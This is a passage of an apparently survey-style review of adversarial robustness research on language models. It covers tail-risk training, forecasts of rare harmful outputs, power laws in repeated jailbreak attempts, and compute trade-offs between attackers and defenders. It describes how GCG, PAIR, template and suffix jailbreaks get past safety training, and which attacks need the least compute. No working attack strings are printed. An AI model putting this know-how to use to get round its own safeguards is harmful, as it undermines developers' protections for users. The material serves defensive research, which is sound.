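| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The tail-trained classifier was the best of the three against random changes and lost almost no ordinary accuracy. But against an attacker who used the classifier's gradients to choose the change, it did no better than a classifier with no defense. Both attackers had the same limit on how much they could alter each pixel, and differed only in whether they searched for a change that would cause an error.

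Robey and colleagues' theory helps to explain why probabilistic robustness sacrifices little accuracy but gives weak protection against attackers. In a simplified two-class task, they proved that the accuracy lost to probabilistic robustness shrinks toward zero at a rate of $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of input dimensions $d$ grows, for any fixed $\rho$ above zero. At $\rho=0$, the loss doesn't shrink. Resisting random changes takes little accuracy because a random change in many dimensions points almost entirely in harmless directions. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, so a random change typically moves only about 1/55 of its length in any one direction, whereas an attacker who knows the harmful direction can put the whole length into it.

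The size of the gap varies. On handwritten digits, the tail-trained classifier kept 26.03% accuracy against the searching attacker, compared with 0.01% after ordinary training and 94.45% after adversarial training. Robey and colleagues also found that lowering $\rho$ added some resistance to search but reduced ordinary accuracy. Tail-risk training can therefore make failures harder to find as a side effect, but its own score doesn't measure that effect.

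### Predicting the worst of many queries

People who attack language models often use software to generate many prompts and see which ones work. This is random sampling from a far more dangerous distribution than that of ordinary use. If a developer can sample from the same distribution, they may be able to predict from a small test how a large attack would go.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried this on several of Anthropic's Claude models. They had a language model generate up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they measured the probability $p_i$ that the target model would give a particular harmful answer. A query that doesn't produce the harmful answer in one test may still have a small chance of producing it in another, and $p_i$ measures that chance.

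They distinguish the worst-query risk, which is the largest $p_i$ among $n$ queries, from the aggregate risk that at least one query succeeds when the attacker tries each once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The aggregate risk can be high even when every single query looks safe.

To forecast the worst query's risk, Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability $p_i$ to a score, $\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$. They take the ten highest scores in a small test and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 10,000, or one in 90,000, should exceed. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too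 low 72% of the time.

Such a forecast is more useful to a developer who has just trained a model than a success rate of zero alone, because it estimates how many more queries of the same kind an attacker would need. However, Jones and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't adapt and that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. The dual of CVaR partly relaxes these assumptions, but a determined attacker violates them.

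The forecasts can fail even without an opponent searching for failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This can happen when the full set of prompts contains a rare, dangerous kind that the small test lacks, because the forecast is then based only on the common kinds.

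Schwarzer and Niekum built a harmless imitation of jailbreaking in which a model had to keep a password secret. A search program optimized the attacks, which made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum then trained the model to make the forecast accurate, allowing only changes that would lower a prompt's risk. On passwords left out of training, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

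The search program had optimized the attack prompts against the model as it was before training, so the near-perfect security suggested by the second figure may not hold against an adaptive attacker, who would search again. Schwarzer and Niekum also proved that two distributions of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst scores, if the number of prompts is large enough. A developer therefore can't rule out failures in the tail by checking that test prompts resemble real ones.

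### Why repeated attempts follow power laws

When someone repeatedly tries a fixed set of requests, a different kind of tail matters, namely the requests that the model almost never answers. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$. Averaged across many requests, however, this chance often falls much more slowly, as a power of $k$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the difference to the spread of $p$ across requests. After many attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from requests with a very small $p$.

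Suppose that $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have resisted all $k$ attempts is then, on average,

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

After 100 attempts per request, the attacker has still failed on about 1% of requests. If $p$ were 50% for every request, which is the same average, that share would be less than one in $10^{30}$. More generally, if the density of $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$, the share eventually falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$, where $k$ is the number of attempts per request. With $b=0.5$, an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to cut the share to a tenth.

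Power laws are another reason why a test with a fixed number of attempts can understate the effect of training. Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and an attack leaves 1% of requests unanswered after a fixed number of attempts. If training then divides every $p$ by 100, the same number of attempts leaves about 10% unanswered, so the attack success rate drops only from 99% to about 90%. The tester sees a modest improvement, although the attacker now needs 100 times as many attempts to get back to 99%.

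Not every model follows this pattern. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* reports that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, didn't follow a power law under repeated jailbreak attempts and lacked the tail of requests that withstand many attempts. The power law also matters less to an attacker who needs an answer to just one request, no matter which, and can avoid the resistant ones by starting with the easiest.

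### Language models trained on the tail

Several groups have trained language models with CVaR, but few have then attacked those models. An early example, *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), used CVaR to make the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J produce less toxic and negative text. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model that lets the user choose the tail level when running it.

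Liu and colleagues' comparisons confirm that the size of the tail used in training matters. On a set of safety prompts, a small model trained with the earlier method on the worst 10% of its answers averaged a safety score of 8.48 over its worst 20%, compared with 5.57 when it was trained on the worst 90%. Their adjustable model, which doesn't need a separate copy for each tail size, scored 8.54.

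Two features of this training limit how well it could protect against an attacker. The levels ran from 10% to 90%, and by the link between $\alpha$ and random tries, a level of 10% corresponds to only ten tries. The tail also consists of the model's random answers to each prompt, averaged over ordinary prompts. The training therefore guards against someone who repeats a question in the hope of a bad answer, but it gives no guarantee about a prompt designed to produce bad answers every time. Liu and colleagues scored answers to standard prompt sets and did not search for such prompts.

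Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, came closer to testing such a guarantee under attack. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to lower the whole distribution of harm scores, and one version gave more weight to the tail, as CVaR does. On prompts like those used in training, 97% of that version's answers were safe, compared with 93% for a standard method that limits only the average harm. Someone drawing such prompts at random would need about 33 tries per unsafe answer instead of 14.

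They then used HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests written to test models. A language-model judge rated the CVaR version's answer less harmful on 28.6% of prompts and the standard method's on 24.9%, and called the rest ties. Across three training runs, each of those percentages varied by more than the gap between them, so the advantage had mostly disappeared on unfamiliar prompts. They also used HarmBench as a fixed list, and nobody adapted the prompts to the trained models.

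Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, did search for bad outputs, though their method doesn't use CVaR. Ordinary reinforcement learning penalizes a bad answer only when the model happens to produce one, so the training signal weakens as bad answers become rare. Zhao and colleagues train a second model to keep producing the answers the first should avoid, and lower the first model's probability of giving them. In a toy case small enough to calculate exactly, ordinary training soon stopped reducing the probability of offensive words, while their method kept reducing it.

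The attack used the model's gradients to find a short suffix for each of ten prompts that would provoke a bad answer. It counted as successful if any of 1,000 sampled answers scored below a low threshold. On models of 135 million and about one billion parameters, attacks appeared to succeed less often after the new training than after standard methods. This is the most direct evidence that training on the tail of a language model's outputs can also hinder someone who searches over inputs. With only ten prompts, though, the outcome of a single attack changes the success rate by ten percentage points. Every search also ran for 250 steps, so the results don't show how much longer an attacker would have to search to reach the success rate seen with standard methods.

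## Who gains when attacker and defender both spend more compute?

Howe and colleagues at FAR.AI varied the compute used by both attacker and defender to measure how much longer an attacker has to search after training. At every model size they compared, more training meant that attackers needed more compute, but the attacker's compute grew by a smaller proportion than the defender's. If both sides double their compute, attacks succeed more often. Even so, an attacker who wants to reach a particular success rate needs more compute than before the extra training.

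### Counting compute on both sides

Howe and colleagues used two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ten Pythia models all learned from the same 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) by the same procedure, so they differ mainly in size. After conversion into classifiers, they range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models they used have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These are more capable and more like current commercial models, but their developer has not released the training data.

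Six of the tasks have two possible answers. The model decides whether an email is spam (Spam), whether a film review is positive (IMDB), which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful (Helpful) or more harmless (Harmless), whether two passwords match (PasswordMatch), and which of two words is longer (WordLength). In a seventh task, StrongREJECT, Qwen2.5 models receive harmful requests, and another language model judges whether they answered. The attack success rate counts only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack, because otherwise a model that is bad at the task would look vulnerable.

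The three attacks, RandomToken, GCG and BEAST, are automated and add a short string of text to the input. RandomToken is a crude baseline. GCG, the main attack, requires access to the model's internals, which someone attacking a closed commercial model doesn't have.

For a model with $N$ parameters, processing one token takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations, and learning from it takes another $4N$. Pretraining, the initial training on general text, therefore took each Pythia model about

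$$6N\times(3\times10^{11})=1.8\times10^{12}\,N$$

operations. The defender's bill for adversarial training has two parts:

$$C_{\text{defense}}=C_{\text{search}}+C_{\text{train}}$$

The defender uses compute to find inputs that fool the model and to train on them. The attacker's compute is measured as the average used to attack a single input. Howe and colleagues usually express both amounts as shares of pretraining compute. A model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to pretrain and ten times as much to attack for a given number of steps, so the same attack uses the same share on every Pythia model.

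The defender's training follows the loop set out earlier, usually with GCG as the attack. An attack of fixed strength soon found almost no failures, so Howe and colleagues increased it from 8 steps to 64 during training. From the fourth round on, 800 of the 1,000 training examples were attacked ones, and the sampling favored recent examples and those with a high loss. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, to keep total compute similar.

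### Larger models without special training

Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on WordLength, size made no clear difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam.

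Chance explains some of this unevenness. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an early report on the project, describes classifiers built from copies of the same Pythia model saved at different points in the last 3% of its pretraining. The classifiers differed widely in how well they resisted attack. These chance differences could matter more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

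Pretraining a larger model is also an inefficient way to gain robustness. In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), the first full version of the study, a 3,000% increase in pretraining compute cut the success rate of a fixed attack on IMDB from 99% to 15%. Size helped most on this task. Adversarial training used less than 2% of pretraining compute and reduced the rate more, from 95% to 2%.

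### The return on attack compute

Attackers face a much more regular relationship than defenders who rely on size. Let $\kappa$ be the compute spent on attacking one input and $\rho$ the attack success rate. On most tasks, the results fall close to a straight line of the form

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so doubling the attack compute multiplies the odds by $2^a$. If $a$ were 1, for example, doubling the compute would raise a success rate of 1% to about 2%, and one of 50% to about 67%. The success rate grows as a power of compute while success is rare, and once failure becomes rare, the failure rate shrinks as a power of compute. More compute keeps raising the success rate, at least within the range that Howe and colleagues tested.

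Larger models often had a smaller $a$, so the attacker gained less from each doubling of compute. There were exceptions, such as BEAST attacks on Spam, where larger models had a larger $a$.

Attacks also improved smoothly with compute after adversarial training, but from a lower starting point. On Spam, an attack that used one millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. If $a$ were 1 both before and after, the attacker would need at least nine times as much compute to get back to 50%, because the odds of success had fallen from 1 to less than 1/9.

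Longer training had a larger effect. The fall from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, mentioned earlier, came in tests with 128 steps of GCG, twice as many steps as in the strongest training attack.

### What the training costs at different sizes

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but they needed more compute in total because each round takes more compute on a larger model. A developer who pays human testers for training examples will care mostly about the number of examples, and by that measure large models have a big advantage.

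*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalyzes the data from Howe and colleagues to estimate how much adversarial training is needed to bring the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack below 10%. The number of training examples required falls with model size as $N^{-0.42}$, so a model ten times larger needs about 38% as many. The compute required grows slowly, as $N^{0.35}$ on IMDB and $N^{0.40}$ on PasswordMatch, so a model ten times larger needs 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute for its defense. Since its pretraining takes ten times as much, adversarial training becomes a smaller share of total training compute. These estimates are imprecise, and the interval for the IMDB exponent runs from 0.15 to 0.54.

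### Transfer as a test of displacement

In the transfer tests mentioned earlier, Howe and colleagues changed the attack in several ways.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Models of every size kept their resistance |
| GCG | BEAST, a weaker attack | Resistance carried over at every size |
| RandomToken | GCG, a stronger attack | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models; large models gained less |
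| GCG | GCG with its text in a slightly different place | Large models kept most of their resistance; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG | GCG with its text in a very different place | No model of any size reliably resisted |

Protection against BEAST was roughly proportional to protection against GCG. This result counts most against displacement, because Howe and colleagues ran BEAST with settings that made it weaker but faster. That makes it the kind of low-compute alternative an attacker might switch to when GCG stops working.

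In the other direction, training on a weak attack gave poor protection against a strong one. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* had reported that only the larger models gained protection against GCG from training on RandomToken. In later experiments, which included larger models, small models benefited more. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learn a simple lesson from RandomToken, such as distrusting strange text at the end of an input. That lesson brings the attack's success rate down from nearly 100%, but it adds little to what larger models already do. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, no model of any size got below the 10% target after training on RandomToken. A developer therefore can't save much money by training only on weak attacks.

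The results for moved text support the critics more, because the attack method stayed the same. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models also cope better with unfamiliar attacks, and that bigger changes to the attack require larger models. The results for slightly moved text fit this idea, because large models handled it better than small ones. For text moved to a very different position, the idea remains a conjecture, because none of the models tested showed the improvement.

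Even there, an attacker who switches to the very different position may need more compute to succeed. Running the attack in that position takes considerably more compute because the computer can't reuse as much of its earlier work from one step to the next. Howe and colleagues therefore ran it only once per model. They report this attack's success rates at a given stage of training, which show that the training didn't transfer but not how much extra compute the attacker needed to get around it.

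### The offense-defense slope

To compare the two sides directly, Howe and colleagues fixed the attack success rate at 2%. For each model size, they plotted the attack compute needed to reach that rate against the compute already spent on adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. The steepness of the resulting line is the offense-defense slope. If $D$ is the training compute, $A$ the attack compute per input and $s$ the slope, a straight line means that

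$$A=c\,D^{s}$$

where $c$ is a constant for the model and the attack. Multiplying the training compute by $m$ multiplies the attack compute by $m^s$.

Every measured slope was below 1, meaning that when the defender doubles training compute, the attacker can get back to a 2% success rate by using less than twice as much compute. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* had reported results somewhat more favorable to defenders, with rough parity on some tasks and an advantage for attackers on others.

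Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the defender uses 16 times as much training compute. The attacker then needs $16^{0.5}=4$ times as much compute per input. The next table repeats this calculation for other slopes, all illustrative, and shows how much more training compute the defender needs to make an attack take ten times as much compute.

| Slope | Attack compute after 16 times the training | Training needed for a tenfold rise in attack compute |
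|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | No amount is enough |
| 0.25 | 2 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 16 times | 10 times |

Only the top row shows pure displacement. At any slope between 0 and 1, attackers gain on defenders in relative terms, even though training keeps raising the compute an attack requires. People who cite only one of these facts can appear to disagree about the evidence when they don't.

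The attacker's gain becomes visible if both sides increase their budgets together. The attack succeeds 2% of the time when $\kappa=A$, so under the earlier straight-line rule its odds of success are

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=\frac{2}{98}\Big(\frac{\kappa}{A}\Big)^{a}$$

If both sides double their compute, $\kappa$ doubles but $A$ grows only by a factor of $2^s$, so the odds of success increase by a factor of $2^{a(1-s)}$. With $a=1$ and $s=0.5$, one doubling on each side raises the success rate from 2% to about 2.8%, and ten doublings raise it to about 40%. With $s=1$, the success rate would stay at 2% no matter how many times both sides doubled their compute.

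However, attackers' and defenders' compute doesn't have to grow at the same pace. A large developer may have far more compute than the people it is trying to stop, so even with a slope of 0.5 it could make attacks take much more compute. But it would soon reach a limit, because at that slope each tenfold increase in attack compute takes a hundredfold increase in adversarial training compute. Suppose a developer has spent 0.001% of its pretraining compute on adversarial training, the amount in the Spam example. Making attacks take ten times as much compute would raise that to 0.1%, which is manageable. Another factor of ten would raise it to 10%, a serious commitment, and a third would raise it to ten times the compute used for pretraining.

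Howe and colleagues report that the slopes are below 1 but don't give their values, so nobody can do this calculation for their models from the published text. At a slope of 0.9, offsetting a tenfold rise in attack compute takes about 13 times as much training, while at 0.1 it takes ten billion times as much. The underlying measurements are also rough. They tested each model on 500 inputs, so a 2% success rate means about ten successful attacks, and they had to estimate where the rate crossed 2% by interpolating between whole attack steps.

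A slope below 1 also makes new methods more useful to attackers than to defenders. If a new attack needs a tenth of the compute, the defender has to raise the compute required for an attack tenfold to offset it. A form of adversarial training that needs a tenth of the compute lets the defender do ten times as much on the same budget, but at a slope of 0.5 this raises the compute required for an attack only about threefold, so the defender would need a hundredfold improvement in training.

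### Would larger models favor the defender?

Howe and colleagues make a more hopeful projection from the same plots. As models get larger, the lines move up (an attack takes a larger share of pretraining compute) and to the left (the defender has spent a smaller share). If this continued, a large enough model would require more compute to attack than to defend, even though the slope for each individual model stayed below 1.

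The slope and the projection are consistent because the slope describes training the same model for longer, while the projection also includes switching to a larger model. A developer could lose ground to attackers with each additional round of training and still gain ground with each new generation of models.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* gives the projection some support. Its test fixes the attack at 128 steps, and the compute for those steps grows in proportion to model size. On a model ten times larger, the attacker therefore uses ten times as much compute, while the defender needs only 2.2 to 2.5 times as much to keep the attack's success rate below 10%. The ratio of attacker to defender compute rises at least fourfold.

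This shift would have to close a very large gap. According to *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, adversarial training takes orders of magnitude more compute than an attack. If training a model with one billion parameters took 1,000 times as much compute as attacking it once, then with exponents of 0.35 to 0.40 the two would become equal in a model roughly 40,000 to 100,000 times larger. The interval for IMDB alone would widen that range to between about 3,000 and 3 million times larger. These figures extend the trend far beyond the data, since no model in the slope comparisons had more than seven billion parameters.

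Adam Gleave, one of the study's authors, interpreted the first results less hopefully. In his October 2024 talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), he called the balance "very offense dominated" and said that model size doesn't change it much. Larger models are harder to exploit, but they are also more valuable to attackers because they can do more. Compute plots leave out this added value. If a model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to attack and is worth ten times as much to the attacker, the incentive to attack it hasn't changed.

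Gleave nevertheless recommended that leading developers do adversarial training, since they have much more compute than FAR.AI and the method works. He expected that enough of it could remove the weakness that GCG exploits, in which meaningless text changes a model's answer. But he thought attacks that manipulate a model the way a con artist manipulates a person might get worse as models become more capable and pick up more accidental patterns in their data.

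### How far the measurements reach

Howe and colleagues measured slopes only for classifiers, because even the smallest models did well on most of the classification tasks and it was clear whether an attack had succeeded. On StrongREJECT, only the models with at least three billion parameters refused more than 90% of harmful requests before any attack. The results apply fairly directly to classifier safeguards, which also sort text into permitted and forbidden, but less directly to the chat models they protect, where Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the benefit of size varied greatly between attacks.

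The results also depend heavily on GCG, which supplied the training examples for the slopes and, in most of the plots, the test attack. A positive slope for GCG shows that training raises the compute GCG needs. The attack that needs the least compute might still have a slope of 0, if it belongs to a family that the training didn't affect. The tests with BEAST and with moved text reduce this worry for closely related attacks, but all of these attacks add a string to an otherwise unchanged input. An attacker who can rewrite the whole message has many more options.

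Other features of the study may make defense look worse than it is. GCG is a demanding test because it uses the model's internals and Howe and colleagues optimized it separately for every input. They also note that finding training examples with GCG takes a lot of compute. Methods that search within a model's internal activity, instead of over text, need less and might change the slopes in the defender's favor. The study also tested adversarial training alone, while developers combine it with other protections.

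Defender and attacker compute are harder to compare than the plots suggest. A developer runs adversarial training once per model, and the result protects every copy against every attacker, whereas the attacker's compute is measured for one input. Suppose that training uses 0.1% of pretraining compute and attacking one input uses 0.0001%. Training then uses as much compute as attacking 1,000 inputs, which would produce about 20 successes at a 2% success rate.

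Whether that is a good exchange depends on the attackers. If thousands of people each attack a model hundreds of times, their combined compute far exceeds the compute used for training, even if each attack uses little. Requiring a single attack to use as much compute as the entire training is therefore a much stricter standard than a defender needs to meet. A developer is protected when an attack needs more compute than the attacker is able or willing to use, regardless of how much training took. However, if the same attack works on many inputs, the per-input figures would overstate the compute needed for each success.

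Defenders can also spend compute after training, by letting the model work longer on each response. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that process both images and text and had received different amounts of adversarial training. The extra compute added more robustness to models that were already robust. The proposed explanation is that a model makes better use of extra compute when an attacked input resembles its training data. Models with little adversarial training also benefited once the researchers limited the attack so that its inputs stayed closer to familiar ones. Adversarial training may therefore make extra compute at response time more effective. The slopes of Howe and colleagues don't include this compute, which the developer has to spend on every query, whether or not it comes from an attacker.

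## Do the compute results carry over to chat models?

Training also raises the compute needed to attack a chat model. The increase tends to be largest for attacks that already needed a lot of compute, and is small for those that needed the least. The clearest measurements come from Ehghaghi and colleagues, who tested ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues measured the offense-defense slope on classifiers, which only sort inputs. The models Ehghaghi and colleagues tested write answers, and an attack counts as successful only if the answer helps with a harmful request.

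### Uneven gains

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks on the 200 requests they took from HarmBench. The gradient search attack is GCG, which Howe and colleagues also relied on. The rewriting attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to reword the request after each refusal. The template attack puts the request into ready-made formats chosen at random. Each attack had up to ten steps per request, and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged the answers.

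The table shows how many trillion operations per request each attack had used, on average, when it first reached a 50% success rate. The figure in brackets is the attack's success rate after ten steps.

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
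| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, after stage 1 | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, after stage 2 | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, after stage 3 | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
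| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Gradient search took 20 times as much compute against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, while the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. An attacker who can choose will use whichever attack needs less compute, so the 2.8-fold increase is the one that matters.

Little of even these gains comes from better resistance, because a larger model takes more compute to run whether or not the attack works. The largest Qwen2.5 model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, and nearly all the compute in gradient search is spent running the target, so the number of search steps rose by only about a third. The template attack's compute grew more slowly, partly because it includes the judge's compute, which doesn't depend on the target's size. But the attack's success rate after ten steps also fell only from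 99% to 94%.

Tulu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of its ordinary training, so we can compare how much compute attacks needed at each stage. In stage 1, the model learned to imitate good answers, and the compute needed for the least demanding attack rose from 9.2 to 52.4 trillion operations. Stage 2 trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and stage 3 rewarded correct answers to tasks that software can check. After both, the figure was 25.7 trillion operations, about half the peak but still 2.8 times the starting value. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the preference data in stage 2 contained few attacks and that the pass-or-fail rewards in stage 3 displaced careful refusals, but they didn't test either explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer who measures the compute needed for attacks halfway through training could badly overestimate how well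 the finished model is protected.

None of those stages was worst-case training. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL comes closer, since its safety-focused reinforcement learning used adversarial prompts in ordinary language. The training worked fairly well against rewriting, whose success rate fell from 98% to 75%. But the compute required by the least demanding attack rose only 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, and gradient search's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Results were similar on JailbreakBench, a second set of requests, where the least demanding attack required 21% more compute and gradient search's success rate rose from 28% to 63%.

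Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the gradient search result to the attack producing strings unlike the natural language used in training. This could explain why the training didn't protect against gradient search, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to it. The least compute an attacker needs didn't fall, because gradient search still takes almost eight times as much as templates. But the result shows that safety training can make one attack easier while making others harder.

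Averages over all requests also hide large differences between categories of harm. Against the SafeRL model, the template attack needed about five times as much compute for harassment, the highest category, as for cybercrime, the lowest. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, the attack achieved more per operation than against the model without safety training. One likely reason is that safety training data cover some kinds of harm much more thoroughly than others.

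These models are small, and ten steps is a short attack. Howe and colleagues ran GCG for up to 128 steps, so "not reached" in the table means only that the attack was still below 50% when it stopped. The three attacks also didn't adapt to each model's defenses, and an attack that needs less compute may exist. The absolute amounts of compute are tiny too. A modern data-center chip can perform hundreds of trillions of operations per second, so at full speed it could perform the operations for any entry in the template column in less than a second.

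The automated judge is another weak point. Ehghaghi and colleagues print one example in which the rewriting attack starts with a request about illegal downloads and turns it into a harmless question about sharing open-source software. The judge still counted the answer as a success. Errors like this would make rewriting seem to need less compute than it does, though they would matter less for templates, which leave the request intact.

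### Making adversarial training cheaper

With an offense-defense slope below 1, developers need to get more protection from each unit of training compute. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they can use less compute by training on shorter attacks. It studies attacks such as GCG that add a string to the end of a request. Longer strings tend to work better, but finding them takes more memory and time.

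Their theorem concerns a much simpler system than a chat model. A prompt contains $N$ worked examples of a linear relationship, each with $d$ measurements, and the model must predict the answer for a new case. The attacker adds $M$ more examples and shifts the measurements in each by up to a fixed distance. If the developer trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples and the attacker later uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the model's expected error under attack is at most

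$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

Only the last term depends on attack length, and it stays the same if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows in proportion to the square root of $M_{\text{test}}$. If test attacks become 100 times longer, the developer needs to make training attacks only ten times longer to keep this bound from rising.

The proof assumes a model with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. The model starts from specially chosen parameters, trains for an unlimited time, and minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial loss rather than the loss itself. The attack can't be much longer than the original prompt, and the size of the allowed shifts grows with $\sqrt{d}$. The theorem gives an upper bound on the error with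 unspecified constants. It describes how the required length grows, but a developer can't use it to determine whether 20 tokens are enough against 120.

Fu and colleagues tested whether training on short adversarial strings protects chat models against longer ones. They trained five models with seven or eight billion parameters on GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with strings of 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG, the attack success rate rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on every model, with correlations above 0.7, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the lengths of the attack and training strings. Training on 20-token strings cut the success rate by at least 30% in all their experiments, even when the attack strings were six times as long.

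The pattern was less regular for suffix attacks left out of training. On some models, the success of BEAST and another attack, GCQ, had no clear relation to the ratio. Two other attacks showed little correlation with the ratio because training had cut their success rates to near zero in most cases.

Training on 20-token strings instead of 50-token strings saved a useful but modest amount of time. Training took 18 to 20 hours with the longer strings, depending on the model, and 12 to 14 with the shorter ones, so cutting the length by 60% reduced the time by only about a third.

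The most informative tests for displacement used attacks that don't add a string. Training on 20-token GCG strings cut the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the prompt, from 84% to 42% on Vicuna-7B and from 71% to 25% on Qwen2.5-7B. It also cut the success rate of DeepInception, a fictional-scenario attack, from 76% to zero on Vicuna-7B. If training only moved failures elsewhere, these attacks should have kept working. But training on longer strings didn't help further against PAIR, which still succeeded 55% of the time on Vicuna-7B after training on 50-token strings. Fu and colleagues report success rates, not the compute each attack needed, so their results don't show how much more compute an attacker would need for rewriting.

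A larger saving may come from not searching over text at all. Text consists of separate tokens, so a search can't move gradually from one to the next and has to try out many candidates. By Ehghaghi and colleagues' accounting, each step of gradient search takes about as much arithmetic as 131 passes through the target model. Latent adversarial training instead changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input:

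$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the part of the model that turns the input into activations, $g_\theta$ is the rest, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. The formula has the same structure as Mądry and colleagues' formula, but the attack changes activations inside the model. Activations vary continuously, so the gradient gives the direction in which to change them. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, which together need about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. That is roughly a fortieth of the arithmetic in one step of gradient search over text, though the two methods may need different numbers of steps.

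Besides using less compute, the approach doesn't require the developer to find the input that would put the model into a bad internal state. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applied it to classifiers and text generators of up to seven billion parameters, and tested them on unfamiliar attacks and on trojans, which are hidden triggers planted during training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) extended the method to harmful behaviors that are hard to remove.

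*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) reduces compute further by skipping the search for harmful changes. It adds random changes to the activations of selected layers for just 20 training steps, then blends the result with the original model to preserve its abilities. Robey and colleagues' image results suggest that this may not protect against an attacker who does search, because their classifier resisted random changes very well but had almost no resistance to harmful ones found by searching.

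The main uncertainty is whether real text can produce activations like the altered ones. If $\epsilon$ is too large, the model learns to resist activations that no text can produce, and if it is too small, training misses real attacks.

### Longer reasoning as a defense

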